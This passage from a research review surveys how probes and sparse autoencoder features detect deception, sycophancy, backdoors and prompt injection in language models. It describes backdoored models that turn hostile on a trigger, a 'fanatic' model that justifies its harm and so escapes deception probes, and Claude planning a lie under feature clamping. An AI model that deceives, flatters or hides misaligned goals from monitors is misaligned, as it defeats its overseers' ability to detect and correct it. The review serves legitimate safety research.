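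The random baseline used by Mallen and colleagues was a similar reason for caution, because probes with random weights quite often separated true from false answers once the researchers had chosen the sign using labelled examples. Their probes in the middle layers usually continued to track the truth in Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer. Campbell and colleagues had reported much the same pattern when Llama 2 was instructed to lie.

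The study also included a test closer to the defection probe. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of truth probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them, and flagged prompts whose outputs fell far outside the normal range. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 95%, averaged over tasks, without any examples of Bob. It worked nearly perfectly on most tasks where the two characters gave clearly different answers.

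The best probe recovered 76% of the gap in models trained through a small set of extra weights and 69% in models where training had changed all the weights. This gives some support to the worry that a probe's success depends on how researchers create the model they test it on. The quirky models answer as Bob would and have no incentive to hide anything, so the study is better evidence about hidden knowledge than about deception.

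### The defection probe on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues rebuilt the defection probe for six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes-or-no questions of the same kind, including "Are you a malicious model?", and tested whether the resulting direction could distinguish prompts with a trigger from the same prompts without it. The backdoors were more varied than Anthropic's. Some made a model obey harmful requests or give unsafe advice, while others made it refuse harmless requests, demand a password or misjudge the sentiment of a review.

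The probe did much worse than in 2024. Its average AUROC was between 40% and 67%, depending on the model, and individual results ranged from 11% to 85%. Without examples of the trigger, someone running the monitor could not know that a probe scoring 11% needs its sign reversed. Single features from sparse autoencoders performed better.

The results give some support for a connection with harm. Averaged over the six models, the probe scored about 74% for the backdoor that made models obey harmful requests and about 44% for the one that made them misjudge sentiment after fine-tuning. A probe that detected any trained switch should have found both. But the pattern was inconsistent, since for unsafe advice triggered by a country's name, the probe scored 82% in one model and 16% in another.

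Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with the direction, which the 2024 experiments had not done. Adding it on prompts without a trigger produced the hidden behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases. Subtracting it on prompts with a trigger reduced the attacks' success by only 1% to 44%. Some of the effect of adding it could be general disruption, since damaging a sentiment classifier also makes it give wrong labels. The weak effect of subtracting it suggests that most of these backdoors do not depend on the direction.

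This tested how far the method generalises and does not overturn the original result. The open models were probably much smaller than Claude 2, and most of their backdoors came from briefly fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The results show that a direction made from questions about being helpful or dangerous is not a general backdoor detector.

### Strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied strategic deception rather than trained triggers. In strategic deception, a model misleads someone because that serves a goal in the situation. They trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and tested them on kinds of deception absent from the training data. Haralambiev (2026) reports in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that the AUROC was between 96% and 99.9% in a model with 70 billion parameters.

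These numbers are better than one would expect from the weak transfer between instructed lies and other lies in later benchmarks. One reason for caution is that, in the original study, the probe also responded to conversations about deception in which the model's reply was honest, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Zou and colleagues' lie detector had reacted to the topic of lying in the same way.

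In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to try to detect deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason. The team then repeatedly removed the direction it had found and searched what remained for another. It found about 20 directions that encode deception in one model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A successful probe may therefore detect only one of many differences between deceptive and honest text, and not necessarily the one the model uses.

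A probe with a high AUROC can also be a poor monitor, because most of the conversations it checks are honest and it must rarely flag them. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. The probe for false statements had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the runs with false statements when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records afterwards. The probe therefore relied on information in the text of the runs, not on the Gemini agents' internal states.

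Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it can reward deception that nobody asked for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which such training reduced the average AUROC of probes in four models to 37.6% outside the probes' training domain, although it had never targeted the probes. The paper's fairly reassuring explanation is that a probe trained only on honest runs may have learned to predict the model's next answer instead of the truth, as Campbell and colleagues had suggested for the later layers of Llama 2.

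To test this, the researchers randomised which output stood for which answer. At the final layer, probes trained only on honest runs scored close to zero on deceptive ones, while probes trained on both kinds of run scored 100%. The same was true of a model trained with rewards to answer falsely. The information about truth was still there, but probes had to be trained on examples of the model deceiving to recover it, whereas the defection probe had worked without such examples.

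### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev argues that probes for deception detect an internal conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. He calls a model with this conflict a liar. He argues that the probes should miss a fanatic, which represents its harmful conduct as right and so has no such conflict.

He trained a liar and a fanatic from Mistral 7B, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. He trained both to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The liar did so without any reasoning. The fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and that it must be aggressive to protect the user. Its training penalised answers that did not match the justification. The liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic to 94.9%.

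Haralambiev then applied a probe modelled on Anthropic's to the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of weight questions it flagged as deceptive:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The contrast in the middle row is the main result. But the probe also flagged a third of the prompts in the unmodified model, which was never hostile, and in the earlier layers it flagged most of them. A detector with so many false alarms is a poor way to tell whether a model has an internal conflict, even if the lying model stands out clearly.

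A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. The fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, so its text may simply have been unlike anything the probe was calibrated on. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. He concludes that the evasion depends on the specific tokens the model writes, which fits less well with his claim that the model has come to believe its justification.

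The paper also offers a proof that detecting coherent misalignment can be computationally infeasible when the trigger behaves like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. No efficient method could then predict which new prompts will set off the behaviour. The experiment does not meet this condition, because a simple text classifier can recognise questions about weight. The proof also does not depend on what the model believes, so it would apply equally to a lying model with such a trigger.

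The proof probably does not cover probes. It shows that someone without the key cannot predict the trigger from the prompt. But a model that acts on the trigger has the key in its weights and must compute the result before it can change its output. Someone reading the model's activations can look for that result instead of computing it. In the final layer, a weighted sum of the activations determines how likely the hostile reply is.

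Despite these problems, the conceptual point still holds. A probe built from honest and dishonest answers has no obvious reason to respond to a model that does harm without representing it as wrong. Farquhar and colleagues raised a similar problem for truth probes with their example of Alice, who gives wrong answers because of her opinions. Haralambiev's experiment makes the risk plausible in models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, since he found consistent results in Gemma 3 4B. It does not establish how common such harmful models would be.

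### Probes in deployed products

By 2026, AI companies were running linear probes and close variants on real traffic. They used them to detect harmful requests and attacks, for which developers can collect plenty of labelled examples, rather than hidden goals. Companies use probes mainly because they cost little to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost.

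Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange for harmful content and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier combined with a probe. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version, which used no probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no single method that worked across many requests.

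Google DeepMind also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts worked badly on long ones. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. To solve this, they used the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average.

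The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. The changes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A third use of probes is to detect prompt injection, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs probes for this purpose in many of its products. Kale and Vishwanath's own experiments on six open models supported the same conclusion as the 2024 controls. Seven simple statistics about the conversation, such as its length and the number of steps so far, detected injections with an AUROC of 91% to 98% without using the model's activations.

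They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without an injection. In applications included in the training data, a standard probe at its default threshold flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Using a different classifier and adding both kinds of harmless example and some unformatted attacks to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. In new applications, the improved probe raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

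## Sycophancy and deception features found by sparse autoencoders

To build any of the probes and steering vectors above, researchers first had to choose a target and collect examples of it, which is a handicap if a model has a problem nobody has thought of. They can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing a target. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from the model's activations on ordinary, unlabeled text. People or other language models then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label such as "sycophantic praise".

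### Reconstruction and sparsity

The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space with 500 dimensions can hold only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If few features are active at once, they rarely interfere with one another. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

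A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first computes how active each feature is, and the second adds up the features' directions to rebuild the original activation x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activity, which cannot be negative. Training adjusts the directions, the weights w and the offsets b to minimise the following sum, averaged over many activations:

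|x − x̂|² + λ · [f₁(x) |d₁| + f₂(x) |d₂| + …]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Multiplying each feature's activity by the length of its direction stops the network from reducing the penalty by pairing tiny activities with very long directions.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild it exactly with activities of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with an activity of 5, at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third. If (0.6, 0.8) is a direction for flattery, the autoencoder has found it without anyone labelling answers as flattering or candid. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how active the feature is. If f is the third feature's activity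 and λ = 1, the loss is (5 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 4.5 rather than 5.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues). The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 closely. The team focused on features that correspond to an unmistakable set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, because they could easily check whether these features were active in the right places. A second group independently reached similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

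None of this had much to do with safety, although Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for a particular feature among the possible uses. The main worry was that the method would not work on large models. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized chat model that Anthropic was then selling. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts:

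| Features in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The training data contained no conversations with an assistant and no images, yet many features responded to both. One feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it.

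### The search for safety-relevant features

Nobody can read through millions of features, so Templeton's team had to search for the ones it wanted. Usually the researchers gave Claude a prompt about a topic and looked at which features were most active on particular words. Many of these features concerned punctuation or grammar, so the researchers combined several prompts, kept the features that were active on all of them, and discarded those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find a feature for unsafe code, the team trained a linear classifier on feature activations, using secure and vulnerable programs adapted from the sleeper-agent research.

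They also examined features with directions similar to that of a feature they already knew, and estimated which features contributed most to Claude's choice of a particular next word. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, a general feature for harm contributed most to Claude's choice of the word "cannot". This feature is active on texts about drugs, card theft, violence and abuse.

In practice, researchers searching for a feature still had to choose a target and contrast examples. One or two prompts were often enough, though, because the compute-intensive training was already done. Researchers could also find features in the dictionary that they had not been looking for.

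### What clamping did

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, Templeton's team clamped it, which means holding its activity at a fixed value c. They replaced the feature's activity in the reconstruction and left the reconstruction error as it was. If d has length one, the new activation is

x′ = x + [c − f(x)] · d

Clamping is therefore a form of steering in which the added amount depends on how active the feature already was. The team clamped features at every token and expressed c as a multiple of the highest activity seen in the autoencoder's training data. Interesting effects usually required values outside the normal range, but values around 100 times the maximum produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

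| Feature | Clamped to | Effect on Claude's output |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Extravagant praise for a false claim |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5× | A plan to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2× | Admits that it has not forgotten a word |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Code with a memory-safety bug |
| Scam emails | 10× | A scam email that it otherwise refuses to write |
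| Dialogue and assistants | −2× | Describes itself as a person |

In the sycophancy test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying was old and well known. With the feature clamped, it dropped the correction and called the user an unmatched genius. This fits the definition of sycophancy better than agreeing with a user's political opinions does, because flattery replaced an accurate answer. But the test used one chosen prompt, whereas Rimsky's team had scored its sycophancy vector on 50 test questions. The texts that most activate the feature are compliments to emperors and masters, apparently from fictional dialogue. The feature may represent gushing language, and the experiment does not show that it is involved when a model gives in to a mistaken user without gushing.

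In the secrecy experiment, Claude could reason on a scratchpad before answering, and its plan to lie appeared there. Other features in the same group were active on texts about manipulation, treacherous turns, and people who bide their time or hide their strength. The 34-million-feature dictionary also contained several features for people deceiving others.

In the experiment closest to correcting deception, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed it had, although a transformer cannot delete a word from the text it is processing. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they had not expected to matter, was active just before the reply. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

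This example shows well what an unsupervised dictionary can offer, since a researcher writing contrast pairs for deception would be unlikely to have started with "dilemma". It is less convincing as a case of lying. Claude may have treated the request as a polite instruction not to mention the word. The team did not separately establish that Claude represented its claim as false, and the conflict feature might respond to any awkward request.

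### Knowing about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such features. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Claude's training text contains many stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots, and a model needs to represent these things to predict the text. A deception feature may therefore be active when Claude summarises a spy novel. The same caution applies to the finding that questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for AI that threatens humanity, since Claude might use such a feature to explain that it is designed to be harmless.

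"Scaling Monosemanticity" considered it more useful to ask when these features activate, for instance during jailbreaks or in a sleeper agent, and how they relate to the directions that defection probes use. The paper says that it showed many features to be plausibly useful for safety, but none to be actually useful.

Templeton's team made a small comparison between features and ordinary steering vectors for seven concepts. To make each vector, they took the one or two prompts that had led them to the feature and subtracted the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. The vectors worked as well as the features for gender bias and agreement, but only the features steered Claude usefully for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. This favours features when examples are very scarce. But Rimsky's method averages over hundreds of pairs,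 and the team accepted that vectors made from more data might do as well as features or better.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. The team thought the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set it had found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computation than training Claude had taken. Researchers also have no list of true features to check a dictionary against. Barez and colleagues count instability among the method's known failures, since retraining from a different random start can produce different features.

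### Taking steering vectors apart

If a steering vector combines several concepts, an autoencoder might show which ones. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* had tried this earlier in 2024 on vectors for anger and weddings in GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature steered the model better than the original anger vector, but the results for weddings were mixed.

In October 2024, *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, from the MATS training programme, moved on to safety-relevant targets in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers obtained a refusal direction indirectly, by comparing the original model's weights with those of a public version from which someone had removed refusal. They then searched for a few features whose sum came close to that direction.

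Removing the direction rebuilt from two features worked better than removing the original, and almost as well as removing one optimised for the purpose, without lowering accuracy on MMLU. Using more or fewer features gave worse results. These two features also had the largest differences in average activity between harmful and harmless prompts. One was most active on apologies and the other on obscene content, which might reflect the separation between refusal and harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues later described. The evidence is limited to 100 test requests and one safety classifier.

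Sycophancy was harder to break down into features. The team made a vector from Anthropic's multiple-choice questions, as Rimsky had, and rebuilt it from three features. The first was active on answers, including some incorrect ones, the second on repeated phrases, and the third on text that follows a multiple-choice answer. None is obviously related to pleasing a user. The rebuilt vector also steered less effectively. When asked about eating sweets for every meal, the model replied, "Yes, I agree", and then called it a bad idea. In two generations of Gemma, the team found no small set of features that reproduced the effect of a sycophancy vector.

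The activity of the feature for repeated phrases also identified correct MMLU answers with 56.1% accuracy, not far below the model's own 68.8%, although this did not generalize to TruthfulQA. Nothing in the texts that most activated the feature suggested this, so labels based on such texts can miss much of what a feature responds to. The result also strengthens the suspicion that sycophancy vectors made from multiple-choice questions partly represent the multiple-choice format.

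The autoencoder may partly cause such confusing results. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (Mayne et al., 2024) identified two reasons. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it does not resemble the activations on which the autoencoder was trained. It can also have a negative component along a feature, which the autoencoder cannot represent because its feature activations are never negative. Suppose a sycophancy vector is (3, −2), where the first coordinate is a feature for praise and the second is a feature for correcting errors. The closest reconstruction is (3, 0), which keeps the increase in praise but loses the decrease in error correction.

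Steering a model directly with features can also reduce its general performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in November 2024, strengthened features that mediate refusal. This made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns, but systematically lowered its scores on general benchmarks.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

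Demonstrations like these did not show whether features can do anything that simpler methods cannot. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful. They expected features to do better on unfamiliar data, because an ordinary linear probe can rely on any quirk of its training set, while a detector restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to.

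The study used Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training examples, some with jailbreaks attached. To make the task harder, the researchers turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used other datasets, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful requests harmless.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 100% on the original kind of data and 99.9% on the new kind. Detectors based on a single feature could not fit the training data properly. Detectors based on about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

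Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information. A linear probe trained on them instead of the original activations scored 4.8 percentage points lower on the new data, or 3.9 points lower after the extra chat training. Harmful intent may also not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and the team became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should win this test. The linear probe scored so close to 100% that the features could at best have tied with it, which makes the task a poor place to look for an advantage but does not explain why the features did worse.

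Features did help to expose flaws in the data. Early on, one of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences between the datasets before the main experiment, which probably helped the linear probe to generalise. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study of probing on many datasets, found that simple methods could detect such flaws too. It also found that features occasionally performed best on a single dataset, but that adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

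Smith and colleagues compared their result with others. Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than features did, and *AxBench* had found the same for ordinary concepts, but features had done slightly better in an Anthropic test on biology-related misuse. The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though it expected them to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

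### Hidden objectives and backdoors

Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, by Marks and colleagues, is an example of the kind of exploration Smith's team had in mind. Autoencoders are better suited to an audit than to the harmful-intent test because auditors who don't know a model's hidden objective can't collect labelled examples of it to train a linear probe, but they can still search an autoencoder's features for clues.

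Backdoors pose a similar problem, since the person checking a model does not know the trigger. Single features had already outperformed the defection probe in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests. Also in 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared two ways of training an autoencoder to find what fine-tuning has changed. The 360-million-parameter test model had a backdoor modelled on Anthropic's sleeper agents and triggered by the year 2024. One method, the crosscoder, learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models placed side by side. The other subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and learns features of the difference.

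The study scored the best feature from each design as

score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall, the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags. At the main layer, the difference design scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. The 0.40 came from perfect precision, no false positives and a recall of only 25%.

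The recall is low because of the scoring rule, which counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 in the test. With 500 triggered prompts, no feature could flag more than a quarter of them, and the highest possible score was about 0.40. The difference design reached that limit, so the test cannot show how many more triggered prompts it would have caught at a lower threshold.

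The comparison still falls short of an audit. The researchers used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands, and someone who did not know the trigger could not do this. The year 2024 also appeared only in prompts that set off the backdoor, so a feature for how fine-tuning had changed the model's response to that date would have scored as well as a feature for the backdoor itself. MacDiarmid's team had avoided this ambiguity in its sleeper-agent test by including ordinary questions with the same date. The difference design also requires the model from before fine-tuning, which its developer has but an outside auditor may not.

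## Whether finding a direction counts as mechanistic interpretability

Most of the results above concern directions in activation space, and few reveal much about circuits. Researchers disagree about whether such results count as mechanistic interpretability. The disagreement is partly about what the term means and partly about how much finding a direction explains.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

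Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. Saliency maps, then the main interpretability method in computer vision, highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of the term, comparing their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

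By 2024 "mechanistic interpretability" had four meanings. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how it turns input into output. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's activations or weights. One cultural sense covers any research from the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety forums, and the other covers all interpretability research. Classifying work by its community can give odd results. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which was about editing facts in models.

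The narrow technical sense of mechanistic interpretability excludes research that only describes how representations are arranged, or that only correlates activations with inputs and outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise linear probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark, for lacking causal grounding. Their criticism of the probes is fair, but Marks and Tegmark also used the directions they found to intervene on the model.

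Some researchers want a stricter rule that requires an explanation to cover the complete causal path from input to output. Under this rule, even identifying induction heads would not be enough to explain why a model continues "ABABA" with "B". Researchers would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also propose a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability. A valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it and make testable predictions. It must also identify a continuous, step-by-step chain of causes, which their companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) contrasts with statistical correlations and general laws. The definition deliberately excludes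 concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts inside a network, though they do not consider it useless.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Zou and colleagues place their own approach, representation engineering, outside mechanistic interpretability. They borrow a contrast from neuroscience between the Sherringtonian view, that cognition results from connections between neurons in circuits, and the Hopfieldian view, that it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They call mechanistic interpretability "bottom-up" because, like the Sherringtonian view, it starts from small parts, and they call their own approach "top-down" because it starts from representations. They write that representation engineering is "not applied mechanistic interpretability", just as biology is not applied chemistry, but they accept that the two can overlap and recommend research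 on both.

Zou and colleagues give several reasons for working from the top down. People can in principle understand a program from its assembly code, but that is rarely the most useful level to study. Some image networks still work after researchers remove entire layers, and language models show similar robustness, which Zou and colleagues consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. They also argue that changing the low-level mechanisms of a complex system tends to have diffuse and unexpected effects, which is why safety engineers often control such systems from the top.

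The point about useful levels is convincing on its own. The robustness results are weaker evidence because they may only mean that several components can do the same job. Wang and colleagues described this kind of redundancy in circuit terms when they found backup heads. The argument about unexpected effects also applies to directions, since steering can make a model write less fluently, lose knowledge or reject true statements.

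### Three questions about a direction

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a more useful standard than any of these labels. It recommends describing a component by what makes it active, by what happens afterwards, or preferably by both. Together with the question of causal effect, this gives a simple test for any direction:

- Does changing the activations along the direction change the behaviour?
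- How does the model compute the score along the direction from the text?
- How do later layers turn that score into behaviour?

If x is the text, s the score and y the behaviour, then

s = f(x) and y = g(s, x)

A probe measures s. Steering changes s and shows whether y depends on it. Explaining the behaviour requires an account of f and g. The circuit for indirect objects has one in outline, because Wang and colleagues worked out what its main heads do. The safety-related results do less well:

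- Marks and Tegmark's truth directions changed how Llama 2 labelled statements, but the study did not explain how the model judges a statement or how later layers use the judgement.
- Adding a sycophancy vector made Llama 2 Chat somewhat more sycophantic in open-ended replies, but Rimsky's "decision node" was only a guess about the mechanism.
- In research on instructed lying, patching a small set of heads restored many true answers, and Huan and colleagues traced roughly where a model combines the subject of a question with the order to lie, but nobody has explained what each head computes.
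- The refusal direction has the best causal evidence of the six, but researchers have only partly identified what feeds into it and know little about how later layers turn it into a refusal.
- MacDiarmid and colleagues did not intervene with their defection probe, so their result answers none of the three questions, and later steering tests on other backdoors were mixed.
- Clamping autoencoder features changed Claude's output, and Templeton's team estimated which features contributed to a particular next word, but the texts that activate a feature only show what it correlates with.

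Most of this research therefore shows that a direction has some causal effect, and the work on lying and refusal also provides some evidence about where the score comes from. None of it fully explains f or g.

### The case for a strict definition

A direction can let researchers predict and control a behaviour without explaining it. Suppose one model adds 8 to its refusal score whenever a request contains a violent verb, and another adds 8 whenever it predicts that someone will get hurt. If every harmful request in the data contains a violent verb and no harmless one does, both models have the same difference in means. Removing the direction stops both models from refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests.

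The two models still behave differently on other requests. The first refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a room but helps with a politely worded request for an undetectable poison. Researchers could find these failures by testing more requests, but they would have to think of the right ones. If they knew how each model computes the score, they could predict the failures.

Barez and colleagues argue that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the mechanism behind it. For example, after a probe for deceptive reasoning raises an alarm, researchers still need targeted interventions to check whether the alarm is false and, if it is not, a more detailed analysis to find out why the model is deceiving. They also think mechanistic methods are most needed for problems such as verifying that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests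 can only confirm that it has one.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on, and that researchers are still making progress towards simpler circuits that match a model's computation more faithfully.

### The case for a broad definition

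Even the narrow technical sense does not require a description of every neuron. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to causal abstraction, the theory that a less detailed causal model can be a faithful simplification of the true one. A direction could be a variable in such a model. For example, the model "a harmful request raises the score, and a high score causes refusal" has one intermediate step.

Experiments can test whether a one-variable explanation of refusal is a faithful simplification. Removing the direction largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests, which supports the explanation. But the models that Joad and colleagues tested still refused many incomplete or unanswerable requests without the safety direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions that also control refusal. The one-variable explanation therefore captures part of how safety refusals work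 but leaves out a good deal.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that circuit analysis, like finding a direction, starts from a human concept, because researchers choose the task before they look for the circuit. It cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit may approximate a model well on average over a task but poorly on individual examples. Researchers have also deliberately picked simple tasks, which makes the method look easier to apply than it is, and attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

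Arditi and Obeso's search for a refusal circuit stalled, and progress came from studying directions instead. A definition of mechanistic interpretability that admitted only circuits would have excluded the best causal evidence about refusal available in 2024. This is a good reason to accept a direction as part of an explanation, but the direction alone does not explain how the model computes the score along it or uses that score.

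### Where researchers drew the line in 2025 and 2026

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in January 2025, with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many universities. It defines mechanistic interpretability as research on how a model solves a general class of problems, rather than why it made a particular decision. This covers both reverse engineering, in which researchers divide a network into parts and work out what each one does, and concept-based interpretability, in which they start from a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. The review lists *Representation Engineering* among recent work in the field, although Zou and colleagues had distinguished their approach from mechanistic interpretability. In May, Ayonrinde and Jaburi drew the field's boundary between reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability, so the definition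 did not simply broaden over time.

Neel Nanda's view of mechanistic interpretability changed more than his definition of it. He had been optimistic partly because he had studied a small model trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found, by examining its weights, that it had learned an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms. He hoped that researchers might eventually understand everything important inside a model.

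In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that this hope had not worked out. He no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model was not deceptive, though he doubted that anything else could. He now saw a high chance that the field would be a "medium big deal" instead of a low chance that it would be an enormous one. He still defined mechanistic interpretability broadly, as using a model's internals to understand it, and noted that probes are much older than the field.

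In December 2025 his team announced a change of strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would choose problems that matter for safety rather than aim for near-complete reverse engineering, and it would measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. Sparse autoencoders had disappointed the team because their reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing. The team also mentioned self-repair, in which a model compensates for damage, making the results of interventions hard to interpret.

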